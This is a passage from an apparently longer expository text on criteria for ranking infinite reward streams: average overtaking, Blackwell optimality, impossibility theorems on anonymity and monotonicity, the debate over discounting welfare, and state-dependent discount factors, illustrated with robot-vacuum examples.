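Running totals don't always settle a comparison. Suppose the robot alternates between collecting 2 grams and emptying its bin, which earns nothing. It can start this cycle immediately, or first do a side job worth c points and start one step later:

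$$u = (2, 0, 2, 0, 2, \dots), \qquad v = (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, \dots)$$

These streams come from the main example in Jonsson's *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (2022), adapted from a 1968 paper by Eric Denardo and Bruce Miller. The running total of u minus that of v is 2 − c after an odd number of steps and −c after an even number. If c is 0.5, u alternates forever between being ahead by 1.5 and behind by 0.5. Neither stream overtakes the other when c is between 0 and 2.

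Average reward ties the two streams whatever c is. Geometric discounting gives

$$V_\gamma(u) - V_\gamma(v) = \frac{2}{1-\gamma^2} - c - \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{2}{1+\gamma} - c$$

so it prefers u when c is below 2/(1+γ). This cut-off is about 1.05 at γ = 0.9 and falls towards 1 as γ approaches 1.

*Average overtaking*, which Arthur Veinott introduced in 1966, reaches a cut-off of 1 without discounting. Let $D_t$ be the running total of u minus that of v, up to and including step t. Ordinary overtaking requires that $D_t$ doesn't stay below zero or keep returning there. Average overtaking requires this only of the average of the $D_t$:

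$$u \succsim v \iff \liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D_t \ge 0$$

In the example, the average of 2 − c and −c is 1 − c, so u is better when c is below 1, v is better when c is above 1, and the two are equally good when c is 1.

| c | Average reward | Overtaking | Discounting, γ = 0.9 | Average overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | tie | u | u | u |
| 0.5 | tie | unranked | u | u |
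| 1 | tie | unranked | u | tie |
| 1.02 | tie | unranked | u | v |
| 1.5 | tie | unranked | v | v |
| 1,000 | tie | v | v | v |

Stream v is u delayed by one step, with c points inserted at the front. The robot earns an average of 1 point per step in its cycle, so the delay loses it 1 point, which is why the cut-off is at c = 1. Jonsson and Voorneveld turn this into an axiom called the *compensation principle*, under which delaying a stream by one step and inserting its average reward at the front leaves it equally good.

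### Letting the discount factor approach 1

David Blackwell had already proposed a similar criterion in 1962. It compares the discounted sums of two streams as γ approaches 1:

$$u \succsim v \iff \liminf_{\gamma\to 1}\; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t (u_t - v_t) \ge 0$$

Jonsson calls this *1-optimality*. Other authors call it *0-discount optimality* or *bias optimality*.

It is closely related to average overtaking because a discounted difference is itself an average of running differences:

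$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(u_t-v_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_t$$

The weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1 and spread more evenly over the steps as γ approaches 1. Georg Frobenius proved in 1880 that if the plain average of the $D_t$ converges to a number, their average under these weights approaches the same number as γ approaches 1.

Average overtaking and the 0-discount criterion can disagree when the plain average does not converge. Jonsson and Voorneveld prove that if one reward stream is at least as good as another under average overtaking, it is also at least as good under the 0-discount criterion, but the reverse can fail. In a finite MDP, the same policies are optimal under both criteria, a result Jonsson credits to Steven Lippman.

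The previous section split a policy's discounted value into g/(1−γ), a constant h, and a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1. Average reward compares only the gains g. The 0-discount criterion compares h when the gains are equal, and Blackwell optimality uses the remainder to break any remaining tie. In Jonsson's example, u and v both have a gain of 1. Their values of h are 1/2 and c − 1/2, which are equal when c is 1. Blackwell optimality still favours u in that case, because u's discounted value exceeds v's by (1−γ)/(1+γ), which is positive at every γ below 1.

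Blackwell optimality still favors earlier reward slightly. It ranks a single point now above a single point at the next step, because 1 is greater than γ however close γ is to 1. The 0-discount criterion and average overtaking rank the two equally.

| Criterion | Monotonicity | Anonymity | Ranks every pair of stationary policies from a given start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | no | yes | yes |
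| Overtaking | yes | yes | no |
| Average overtaking and 0-discount | yes | yes | yes, in finite MDPs |
| Blackwell optimality | yes | no | yes, in finite MDPs |

Some economists still see impatience in overtaking and average overtaking, because both rank 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, …. They would rank the two streams equally. But Jonsson and Voorneveld note that a criterion that does so cannot satisfy both monotonicity and stationarity. If the streams were equally good, then by stationarity they would remain so with a 1 put in front of each. This would make 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … as good as 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and therefore as good as 0, 1, 0, 1, …. But the first of these three streams is higher than the last at the first step and identical afterwards, so monotonicity makes it strictly better. Under average overtaking, swapping two rewards makes no difference to a stream's ranking, but delaying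 every future reward by one step lowers the stream's value by its average reward.

### Jonsson's axioms and theorems

Jonsson shows that average overtaking is much harder to avoid than a fix for one awkward example would be. He starts from five axioms, A1 to A5, on a transitive ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. His second theorem adds A6.

- A1, monotonicity: higher rewards at some steps and lower at none make a stream strictly better.
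- A2, anonymity: swapping the rewards of two time steps leaves a stream equally good.
- A3, consistency with finite streams: if u is strictly better than v whenever we replace everything after step n with zeros, for every large enough n, then u is at least as good as v.
- A4, stationarity: a shared first reward never affects a ranking.
- A5, additivity: adding the same stream to both sides never changes their ranking.
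- A6, comparability: the ranking compares any two streams of expected rewards that stationary policies produce.

His first theorem is that if a stationary policy is optimal under a ranking that satisfies A1 to A5, it is also optimal among stationary policies under average overtaking. Optimal under the ranking means at least as good as every other stationary policy from every starting state.

Jonsson's example shows how the proof works. Let D be the stream of running differences, which at c = 0.5 is 1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5, …. At each step, u − v is the change in the running difference, so the stream u − v equals D minus (0, D), a copy of D delayed by one step. By additivity, u is at least as good as v exactly when D is at least as good as (0, D).

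Suppose D is at least as good as (0, D). By stationarity, (0, D) is then at least as good as (0, 0, D), so D is at least as good as (0, 0, D). Because D repeats every two steps, it is the same stream as (1.5, −0.5, D), which differs from (0, 0, D) only in the first two rewards. The argument for finite streams therefore applies, and D can be at least as good as (0, 0, D) only if 1.5 − 0.5 ≥ 0, which holds. For general c, the condition is (2 − c) − c ≥ 0, so a ranking that satisfies the axioms can select u only if c is at most 1. The same argument with the streams reversed shows that it can select v only if c is at least 1.

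For other stationary policies, the expected rewards approach a repeating pattern exponentially fast. If two policies have equal gains, the argument extends to their running differences, and A3 covers the part that decays. If their gains differ, the policy with the higher gain is already strictly better under the axioms.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. The overtaking criterion satisfies A1 to A5, but it has no optimal policy in Jonsson's example when c is between 0 and 2. His second theorem adds A6 and a continuity axiom, A7. A7 implies that if u is at least as good as v when any bonus, however small, is added to u's first reward, then u is also at least as good as v without the bonus. Any ranking that satisfies all seven axioms agrees with average overtaking on every pair of streams from stationary policies. Average overtaking always has an optimal stationary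 policy in a finite MDP, so any such ranking has one too.

Jonsson admits that he adopted A6 and A7 out of necessity, without independent justification. His third theorem replaces them with the compensation principle and otherwise assumes only monotonicity and additivity. In the proof, the compensation principle makes D as good as the stream that starts with D's average and continues with D. By monotonicity, that stream is at least as good as (0, D) exactly when the average is at least 0, which is the definition of average overtaking.

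The third theorem seems the more persuasive of the two, because the amount of compensation isn't arbitrary. Suppose inserting a reward c in front of the cycle 2, 0, 2, 0, … leaves it equally good. By stationarity, inserting c twice does too. But inserting c twice delays the cycle by exactly one full round, so the new stream differs from the original only in starting with c, c instead of 2, 0. These pairs must have equal sums, so c is 1. Someone who rejects the principle in this case has to say that no value of c exactly compensates for the delay. Ordinary overtaking has this consequence. It ranks the stream with c inserted once below the original if c is 0 or less and above it if c is 2 or more, and leaves the two unranked if c is in between.

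### What the axioms rule out

Jonsson tests the axioms by constructing rankings that each violate one of them. One ranking compares the running totals only after an even number of steps. Of the first five axioms, it violates only stationarity. In the example, it picks v whenever c is above 0, because v is then ahead at every comparison. An owner who reads the robot's total only at midnight makes a similar mistake, because the result can depend on where the robot is in its cycle at that time.

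Another ranking, which violates only additivity, cubes every reward before adding. It ranks 3, 0 above 2, 2, since 27 is more than 16. If we add 1 point to the second step of each, the order reverses, because 3, 1 scores 28 and 2, 3 scores 35. This ranking also puts 3, 0, 3, 0, … above a steady 2 points per step, although the steady stream has a higher average. An owner who cares more about big successes than steady work may find that reasonable, but should put that preference into the reward function if they want to use Jonsson's theorems.

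The theorems also don't account for attitudes to risk, because Jonsson ranks streams of expected rewards. A robot that satisfies his axioms must prefer an even chance of 1 point or 4 points to a guaranteed 2 points, because the gamble's expected reward is 2.5 points.

Jonsson's results cover finite MDPs and stationary policies. A policy that counts steps can produce a reward stream whose average never converges, like the doubling blocks of 1s and 0s in the first section. Jonsson couldn't determine whether his first theorem holds for such policies in finite MDPs, and it fails when the number of states is infinite.

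### When no policy overtakes the rest

Under ordinary overtaking, a process may have no optimal policy even if it lacks a rigid cycle like the robot's. In 1965, Barry Brown described such a process, in which no policy overtakes all the others, although one stationary policy overtakes all other stationary ones. *A counterexample on overtaking optimality* (Nowak and Vega-Amaya, 1999) gives a process that has no optimal policy even among the stationary ones. The influence of its starting point fades exponentially fast, so slow mixing doesn't explain the result.

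One response, common among economists such as Brock, is to call a policy optimal if no rival is strictly better, even if the policy is not at least as good as every rival. Both choices in Jonsson's example pass this weaker test when c is between 0 and 2, so the criterion cannot be used to decide which one the robot should take.

*Sporadic overtaking* is weaker still. A policy passes if no rival is strictly ahead at every step from some point onward. *Sporadic Overtaking Optimality in Markov Decision Problems* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and Solan, 2017) gives an example in which an agent can stay put and earn nothing, or go round a loop that earns 1 point and then loses it. The running totals are 0, 0, 0, 0, … for staying and 1, 0, 1, 0, … for looping. Gale's version ranks looping higher because looping's total is never behind and is often ahead. But staying passes the sporadic test because it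 draws level at every second step.

Flesch and colleagues prove that a finite MDP always has a stationary policy that passes this test if every action has only one possible outcome. Any Blackwell-optimal policy passes. They also find processes with chance outcomes in which every policy fails the test.

A policy can satisfy an overtaking criterion without being the best for any particular number of steps. Suppose a robot earns nothing while it waits, but can take 1 point at any time and then lose 3 points per step forever. If the run ends after a known number of steps, the best plan is to take the point on the last step. Waiting forever is therefore never the best plan for a known ending, but it satisfies the criterion because every other plan eventually falls behind it and stays behind.

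### When flipping a coin helps

*Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) studies agents trying to reach a target. One plan overtakes another if, for every large enough t, the first is strictly more likely to have reached the target by step t.

In one example, randomising beats every fixed plan. Suppose a robot has lost its charging dock. An ordinary search finds the dock with probability 1/2 at each step. The robot can also sprint, but only once. A sprint finds the dock with probability 3/4 but forces the robot to rest for the next step. A sprint and a rest leave a 1/4 chance of failure, the same as two steps of ordinary search, so a robot that sprints at a fixed time is ahead of one that never sprints for one step and then level again.

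Now suppose the robot flips a coin before each step to decide whether to sprint, and stops flipping once it has sprinted. At every step, there is some chance that it has just sprinted and has not yet taken the rest that a sprint requires.

| Chance of having found the dock after | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search only | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 93.75% |
| Sprint at step 2 | 50% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 93.75% |
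| Coin flip at each step | 62.5% | 78.1% | 88.3% | 93.95% |

The coin-flipping robot stays ahead of both fixed plans from step 3 onward, though its lead keeps shrinking. It isn't optimal either, since a robot that sprints with probability 1/4 at each step overtakes it from step 3. That robot is more likely to have saved its sprint for later. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that every plan, randomised or not, loses to one that shifts some of its chance of sprinting to later steps.

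This failure depends on a strict reading of overtaking. If the robot earns a single point for finding the dock, its expected total at any time is the probability that it has found the dock by then. That probability approaches 1 under every plan, so the differences between plans shrink to zero, and Gale's version ranks all the plans as equally good.

The strict reading can also favour a plan that is worse in practice. In another of their examples, one plan reaches the target with probability 11% at every step, while the other has a 50% chance at the first step and 10% at every step after that. The first plan overtakes the second, but only from step 53, when each has about a 0.2% chance of not having reached the target. The first plan takes 9.1 steps on average to reach the target, compared with 6 for the second. If the robot instead earned 1 point for every step after it reached the target,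 the second plan's expected total would end up about 3.1 points higher, and overtaking would favour it. A designer who wants the robot to find the dock quickly should therefore reward time on the dock and not just arrival.

These failures may be rare. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that when transition probabilities are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, a single deterministic stationary policy overtakes every other stationary policy. *Overtaking and Almost-Sure Optimality for Infinite Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Leizarowitz, 1996) gives necessary conditions and sufficient conditions for an overtaking-optimal policy in finite-state processes.

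### What a designer gets and gives up

The most obvious advantage of overtaking criteria is that they count early rewards in full without discounting later ones. The mopping robot that earns 1 point by flooding the floor and loses 10,000 points 1,000 steps later is behind from then on, so it has no reason to flood. The same is true if the damage takes a billion steps. Overtaking criteria also solve the problem with tasks that end, since they rank a robot that collects 90 grams before it stops above one that stops immediately.

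However, under overtaking, as under average reward, a permanent improvement justifies any finite loss of reward, because the running total eventually catches up, even if that takes longer than the robot will last.

Ordinary overtaking is also awkward to compute with. It gives no score to a single stream, so the designer can't store a value for each state and improve it by repeated sweeps. Average overtaking is easier in a finite MDP, because a program given the rules can find the policies with the highest gain and then, from those, choose the one with the highest h.

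This is harder for a robot that has to learn from experience, because h matters only when two gains are exactly equal, and estimates from noisy data almost never are. Suppose two policies both earn 1 point per step in the long run, but one wastes 500 points at the start. If noise makes the wasteful policy's estimated gain 1.0001 and the other's 1, the robot chooses the wasteful one without comparing the early losses. The designer can have the robot treat gains within 0.0001 as equal, but it will then also ignore real improvements of up to 1 point every 10,000 steps, so the designer has to choose a timescale again.

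## Can a rule treat every moment alike and still rank every future?

Geometric discounting can rank any two bounded reward streams, but it favours earlier rewards. Overtaking criteria treat all time steps alike, but they leave some pairs of streams unranked. Since the 1960s, economists have looked for a rule with neither fault, mostly to compare the welfare of successive generations.

### Two modest demands

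The two demands are anonymity and monotonicity. An owner who accepts anonymity doesn't mind whether the robot vacuum collects 5 grams on Monday and 2 on Tuesday or the other way round. When the steps are generations, anonymity means that nobody's welfare counts for less because of when they were born.

Monotonicity makes every extra gram count. An owner who rejects it would be willing to throw away dust the robot has already collected.

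*Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) points out that if the robot runs for a known number of steps, the plain total of its rewards treats every moment alike and ranks every future. The difficulty arises only when reward streams never end.

### Continuity and impatience

Peter Diamond (1965) proved in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* that no complete and transitive ranking satisfies anonymity, monotonicity and continuity together. Continuity means that if a sequence of streams approaches some stream u, and each stream in the sequence is at least as good as v, then u is also at least as good as v.

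The proof is easy if one stream approaches another whenever the rewards at each fixed step do. Consider a single point that arrives later and later:

$$(1,0,0,0,\dots),\quad (0,1,0,0,\dots),\quad (0,0,1,0,\dots),\quad \dots$$

By anonymity, all streams with 1 point at a single step and 0 at every other step are equally good. As the point moves later, the reward at any fixed step becomes 0 and stays 0, so the streams approach the stream of all zeros. By continuity, getting nothing forever is then as good as getting 1 point now, which violates monotonicity.

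Diamond's theorem also holds for a stricter notion of closeness, in which the distance between two streams is their largest difference at any single step. The delayed point then stays at a distance of 1 from the zero stream however late it arrives, so the theorem needs a different proof, which is given below.

Continuity alone doesn't force a ranking to favour early rewards, since a designer could give the second step more weight than the first and let the weights shrink after that. Stationarity rules out such weights. Let u be the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and suppose swapping its first two rewards makes no difference, so 0, 1 followed by u is as good as u. By stationarity, we can put another 0, 1 in front of both, so 0, 1, 0, 1 followed by u is also as good as u. Repeating this gives streams that approach 0, 1, 0, 1, …, which must then be as good as u by the easier form of continuity. But the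 previous section showed that stationarity and monotonicity don't allow that tie. By a similar argument, the swapped version can't rank above u either, so u, which has the 1 first, must rank higher.

Koopmans found a connection of this kind in 1960 and pursued it with Diamond and Richard Williamson in *Stationary Utility and Time Perspective* (1962). In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he summed up the finding that no utility function over all consumption paths can be neutral about timing and also satisfy the other reasonable postulates. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, quote his account of the work, which began as an attempt to define impatience, not to defend discounting. He was surprised to find that his axioms already implied impatience.

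### Why the real numbers run out

Even without the continuity axiom, no function that gives each stream a real-number score satisfies both anonymity and monotonicity, as Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) notes that this holds even if there are only two possible rewards, such as 0 and 1.

To see why, we can list all the fractions between 0 and 1 in an order such as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5 and so on, and assign one to each day. For any number r between 0 and 1, the robot can clean on the days whose fraction is below r, for a reward of 1, and rest on the others, for a reward of 0. Each r gives a different stream of rewards.

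Suppose some score satisfies both demands. By monotonicity, adding one day of cleaning to the stream for r = 0.4 must raise its score. This leaves a gap on the number line between the old score and the new one. We can now compare the improved stream with the stream for r = 0.45.

| Fraction assigned to the day | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
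| r = 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r = 0.4 with an extra day of cleaning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with the extra day moved | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r = 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the extra day of cleaning from the first day to the seventh is a swap, so by anonymity it doesn't change the score. The stream for 0.45 has a 1 wherever the moved version does, and on infinitely many other days, such as the one assigned 3/7, so by monotonicity it scores higher. The whole gap for 0.4 therefore lies below the gap for 0.45.

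The same argument works for any two values of r, because infinitely many fractions lie between them. So each number between 0 and 1 has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as numbers between 0 and 1. But Georg Cantor proved that there are more of these numbers than fractions, so the score can't exist.

A discounted sum avoids the contradiction because moving the extra day of cleaning later reduces its value, from 1 to 0.53 at γ = 0.9.

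Basu and Mitra's result can also be used to prove Diamond's theorem when rewards can take any value from 0 to 1. Suppose a complete ranking satisfies continuity and monotonicity. Compare any stream with a constant stream that gives reward c at every step. As c rises from 0 to 1, the constant stream starts out no better than the given stream and ends up no worse, so by continuity the two are equally good at some c. We can use that c as the stream's score, but by Basu and Mitra's result, no such score is compatible with anonymity.

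Ordinary overtaking leaves some pairs of streams unranked. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) prove in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* that von Weizsäcker's version also has no score that agrees with it on every pair it does rank. In the paper's 2009 version, they further show that Basu and Mitra's impossibility holds even if a rule must prefer an improved stream only when the improvement occurs at infinitely many steps.

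### Rankings that nobody can write down

Streams can be ranked without being given scores, and Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete rankings satisfy both anonymity and monotonicity. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) sketches the argument. The first step is to rank one stream above another if we can reorder finitely many of its rewards so that it is never lower than the other and sometimes higher. This ranking satisfies both demands but leaves many pairs unranked. A lemma by Edward Szpilrajn shows that we can fill in the missing comparisons without changing the existing ones.

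Szpilrajn's lemma depends on the *axiom of choice*, which lets mathematicians assume they can pick one member from each of infinitely many sets, even without a rule for picking. The proof therefore doesn't show how the missing comparisons come out.

*Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, 2010) describes a construction that illustrates the problem. In the previous section's example with c = 0.5, the stream 2, 0, 2, 0, … has the higher running total after an odd number of steps, and the stream 0.5, 2, 0, 2, … has the higher total after an even number. We could rank them by declaring the odd steps decisive. To rank every pair of streams this way, we have to decide for every set of steps whether that set or its complement is decisive. The decisions must also be consistent with each other. For example, the steps shared by two decisive sets must themselves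 form a decisive set. Mathematicians can prove that a consistent list of decisions exists, but nobody can specify one.

Rankings of this type also violate stationarity. If the odd steps are decisive, the first stream is better because it is ahead after odd numbers of steps. Putting a zero in front of both streams shifts that lead to even numbers of steps, so the ranking reverses.

Zame and Lauwers both prove that every complete ranking with these properties has the same defect. Zame's proof generates two streams, x and y, by flipping a fair coin for each day to decide whether the robot cleans. If the ranking is regular enough for the event "x is better than y" to have a probability, that probability must be 0 or 1, because reordering finitely many days never affects the ranking. By symmetry, "y is better than x" has the same probability, and they can't both be 1, so both are 0. The two streams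 are then almost certainly tied. But reversing y's first coin flip gives another fair random stream, which must also almost certainly tie with x. Monotonicity ranks one version of y above the other, so x can't tie with both, and the event can't have a probability.

The ranking must therefore be so irregular that, for some random streams, the probability that one beats another is undefined. Zame shows that we can't prove from the usual axioms of set theory that such a ranking exists if we replace the axiom of choice with a weaker version that is enough for almost all of economics. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can prove that any explicitly defined ranking satisfies both demands. When rewards can take any value from 0 to 1, this remains true even if we require a stream to rank higher only when its reward is higher at every step.

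Lauwers uses a different method to reach a similar conclusion for streams of 0s and 1s, and requires only that improvements at infinitely many steps count. He borrows the mathematician Hermann Weyl's comparison of a proof like Svensson's to learning that a treasure exists but not where it is. Svensson's proof establishes that a ranking exists without constructing one, and the later results show that no such ranking can be constructed explicitly.

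Zame also claimed, wrongly, that any such ranking must tie almost all pairs of streams. In a forthcoming correction, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen adapt Svensson's proof to get a ranking that ties almost none. They confirm that Zame's other theorems are correct.

### What each way out gives up

A designer who discounts gives up anonymity, and one who uses ordinary overtaking gives up completeness.

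Average reward weakens monotonicity by ignoring improvements that are too rare. If there are only finitely many possible rewards, it still ranks a stream higher when every reward goes up.

Economists have studied how much monotonicity a score can keep. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) describes another rule by Basu and Mitra, which applies when rewards are whole numbers starting from 0 or 1 and scores a stream by its lowest reward. It satisfies anonymity and ranks one stream above another whenever every reward is higher. But it ties 1, 5, 5, 5, … with 1, 1, 1, 1, …, so a robot that has had one bad day has no reason to do well on any other. If rewards can take any value from 0 to 1, no score satisfies both anonymity and this weaker form of monotonicity. Researchers are still studying intermediate conditions, as in *A Social Welfare Function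 Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026).

Graciela Chichilnisky proposed in 1996 that a ranking should avoid two kinds of dictatorship. Under a *dictatorship of the present*, whenever one stream is better than another, changes beyond some date can't alter that. Under a *dictatorship of the future*, changes before any given date can't. Discounting has the first fault when rewards are bounded, and average reward has the second. A rule can avoid both by adding a term for the far future to a discounted sum, for example:

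$$V(r) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t + \lambda\, g(r)$$

Here g is the average reward and λ is a positive weight. At γ = 0.9, sucking up the gravel and wrecking the motor is worth 15 points and steady cleaning is worth 10 + λ, so cleaning is better if λ is above 5.

This rule still isn't anonymous, because the first term favours early rewards. It can also make the robot procrastinate. Suppose λ is 100 and the robot can do its 100 steps of mapping at any time. The map raises its average reward by 0.2, which adds 20 points no matter when the robot makes it. Mapping also loses the robot about 10 discounted points if it starts now, 9 if it waits one step, and 3.5 if it waits ten. Starting a step later is always better, so there is no best time to start, and a robot that recalculates at every step never makes the map.

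A designer can also fix an end date and use the plain total of reward until then. But if day 1,000 is the last day counted, the robot has no reason to keep its motor intact for day 1,001. The designer could assign a value to the motor's condition on the last day, but this requires a judgement about what happens afterwards, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out for a nation's savings.

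Chichilnisky and colleagues prefer to assume that humanity will die out at an uncertain date. We can then add up everyone's welfare without discounting and take the expected value, which is finite as long as the expected number of people who ever live is finite and each person's welfare is bounded. Everyone who lives counts equally, and later generations get less weight only because they may never exist.

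### The dispute over discounting welfare

Ramsey thought that discounting later enjoyments "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". The economist Roy Harrod called it "a polite expression for rapacity". Chichilnisky and colleagues calculate that, at a discount rate of 2% a year, a life that starts 35 years from now counts half as much as an identical life that starts today. They find it hard to defend treating people differently because of their date of birth. *Sustainable Growth and the Green Golden Rule* (1993) adds that discounting makes very distant harms, such as those from nuclear waste, almost disappear when projects are evaluated. It suggests that economists discount welfare mainly because they lack a convincing alternative.

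The economist Kenneth Arrow gave two replies, which he credited to Koopmans. One is that the impossibility results make equal treatment incoherent. The other is that equal treatment demands too much of people alive now. Suppose the first generation can make an investment that pays a small return forever. Without discounting, the returns add up without limit, so if that generation invests anything less than its whole income, it ought to invest more.

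The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works out the best saving rate for a simple economy in which capital earns a constant return μ:

$$s = \frac{\mu-\delta}{\sigma\mu}$$

Here δ is the yearly rate at which society discounts welfare, and σ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a return of 5% a year, the values of δ and σ that three economists used in climate change studies give very different results.

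| Study | δ | σ | Share of output to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline (1992) | 0 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Nordhaus (1994) | 3% | 1 | 40% |
| Stern (2007) | 0.1% | 1 | 98% |

A saving rate of 98% is absurd, especially since the formula gives the same rate however poor the country is. But it results from Stern's low σ as well as his low discount rate. Cline doesn't discount at all, yet he gets a much lower saving rate because he uses a higher σ. Doubling Stern's σ to 2 would cut the rate to 49%. Someone who thinks that poor people today shouldn't give up so much for richer people later can therefore choose a higher σ, without giving later people less weight because they are later. The model also leaves out technological progress.

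Discounting can lead to extreme results too. The Encyclopedia describes a model in which production needs both machines and a resource that can run out. In the best plan, consumption eventually falls towards zero with discounting but rises forever without it.

In other cases, zero discounting leaves no best option. Suppose society has one cake that never spoils, and each generation's welfare is the square root of its share. If 100 generations share the cake equally, their total welfare is 10, and if 10,000 share it, the total is 100. Sharing it among more generations is always better, but sharing it equally among infinitely many leaves each with nothing, which is the worst outcome.

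Koopmans thought it foolish to settle on a discount rate before working out what it implies. This seems right, and it is a reason not to treat either a zero or a positive rate as beyond question.

### Does a reward signal have to meet the same demands?

Zame points out that the two demands also describe a single agent who is perfectly patient and prefers higher payoffs. The theorems therefore apply unchanged to reward streams, but the moral case for anonymity doesn't always carry over. For example, an owner who cares more about clean floors this week than next year isn't being unfair to anyone. Chichilnisky and colleagues argue that Koopmans and Diamond were themselves thinking of a single consumer planning their own future.

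Ramsey's moral objection to discounting applies in full when a reward stands for what happens to other people. If water from the mopping robot eventually brings down a neighbour's ceiling, a designer who discounts gives the neighbour's loss less weight because it comes later.

The impossibility proofs also rely on far more streams than any robot could produce. A robot's policy is a computer program, and all possible programs can be put in one endless list. If the environment and starting state are fixed, each program yields one stream of expected rewards. Basu and Mitra's proof requires a different stream for every number between 0 and 1, which is more than any list can hold. For the streams on a list, there is a complete ranking that satisfies both demands and can be expressed as a numerical score. We can build it by placing the streams one at a time, although some placements may depend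 only on the order of the list.

For stationary policies in a finite MDP, average overtaking avoids such arbitrary choices, but its ranking is not continuous. A robot that wastes 500 points at the start ranks above one that doesn't if it then earns even slightly more per step, but ranks below it if the two then earn the same per step.

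## When do coherent preferences need a discount factor that varies with the state?

Koopmans's axioms concern streams of outcomes with no chance events and lead to a single discount factor for every step. A robot moves between states and chooses what to do in each, so its designer might want a delay to matter more in some states than in others. Pitis gave a small example of preferences that look reasonable but fit no constant discount factor, then derived from axioms the kind of factor such preferences need.

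### Three paths along a cliff

An agent walks along a cliff forever, on a high, a middle or a low path. At each step it can stay on its path or jump down one level, but it can't climb back up. Its designer assigns these utilities to seven walks.

| Walk | Utility | Value fitted at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low forever | 100 | 100 |
| Middle, then low forever | 80 | 80 |
| High, middle, then low forever | 70 | 70 |
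| Middle for one extra step, then low forever | 70 | 70 |
| High for one extra step, then middle, then low forever | 60 | 60 |
| High forever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle forever | 0 | −20 |

Fitting a constant discount factor of 0.9 requires a reward for each move. An extra step on the middle path turns a walk worth 80 into one worth 70, so its reward must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. An extra step on the high path turns 70 into 60, so its reward must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. These rewards also fix the value of staying on a path forever, which is −3/(1 − 0.9) = −30 for the high path and −20 for the middle one. The designer wanted 50 and 0, so the fitted values are wrong and rank the two walks in the reverse order.

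No other γ helps. Each step must earn 70 − 80γ on the middle path and 60 − 70γ on the high path, a difference of 10(1 − γ). The value of staying on a path forever is its reward per step divided by 1 − γ, so staying on the middle path is always worth exactly 10 points more.

No constant γ can fit both paths. Under a constant γ, putting off a jump by one step multiplies its advantage over never jumping by γ. On the high path, jumping now is worth 20 more than never jumping, and jumping one step later is worth 10 more, so γ has to be 0.5. On the middle path, the advantage falls from 80 to 70, so γ has to be 0.875. Pitis gives a set of rewards and discount factors that reproduces every utility in the table.

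| Move | Reward | Factor | Reward fitted at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 10 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 | −10 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | 0.875 | −2 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 | −2 |
| Stay high | 25 | 0.5 | −3 |

For example, staying high forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and staying high for one extra step before going down is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60.

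A designer could keep γ = 0.9 by letting the reward depend on the agent's past moves. Staying high would then earn 25 on the first step, 13.9 on the second, 7.7 on the third and so on, for a discounted sum of 50. But this reward isn't Markov unless the state records the past moves, so the designer has only moved the varying factor into the state.

### Seven axioms

Pitis's axioms concern preferences between pairs of a starting state and a policy. He assumes that these preferences don't depend on the date or on what happened earlier, which a designer can always arrange by adding enough history to the state. The first four axioms are the expected-utility axioms from the first section, restated in terms of strict preference. The other three are as follows.

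- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: two policies are equally good if they differ only in situations that never arise.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks plans the same way just before an action as just after it, before it sees where the action has led.
- Horizon continuity: if an agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as n grows.

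From these he derives a formula for the utility of taking action a in state s and then following a policy Π:

$$U(s, a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s',\Pi)\big]$$

Here s′ is the next state, R is a reward, and Γ is a positive factor that can differ for every state and action.

For the proof, suppose the agent is about to take action a in state s and is comparing plans Π for what to do next. We can score each plan by its utility before the action, U(s, aΠ), or by its expected utility after the action, E[U(s′, Π)]. By dynamic consistency, both scores rank plans, and lotteries over plans, the same way. Two utilities that represent the same preferences over lotteries can differ only by a positive affine transformation, so the first score equals the second times a positive number, plus a constant. We call the number Γ(s, a) and the constant R(s, a).

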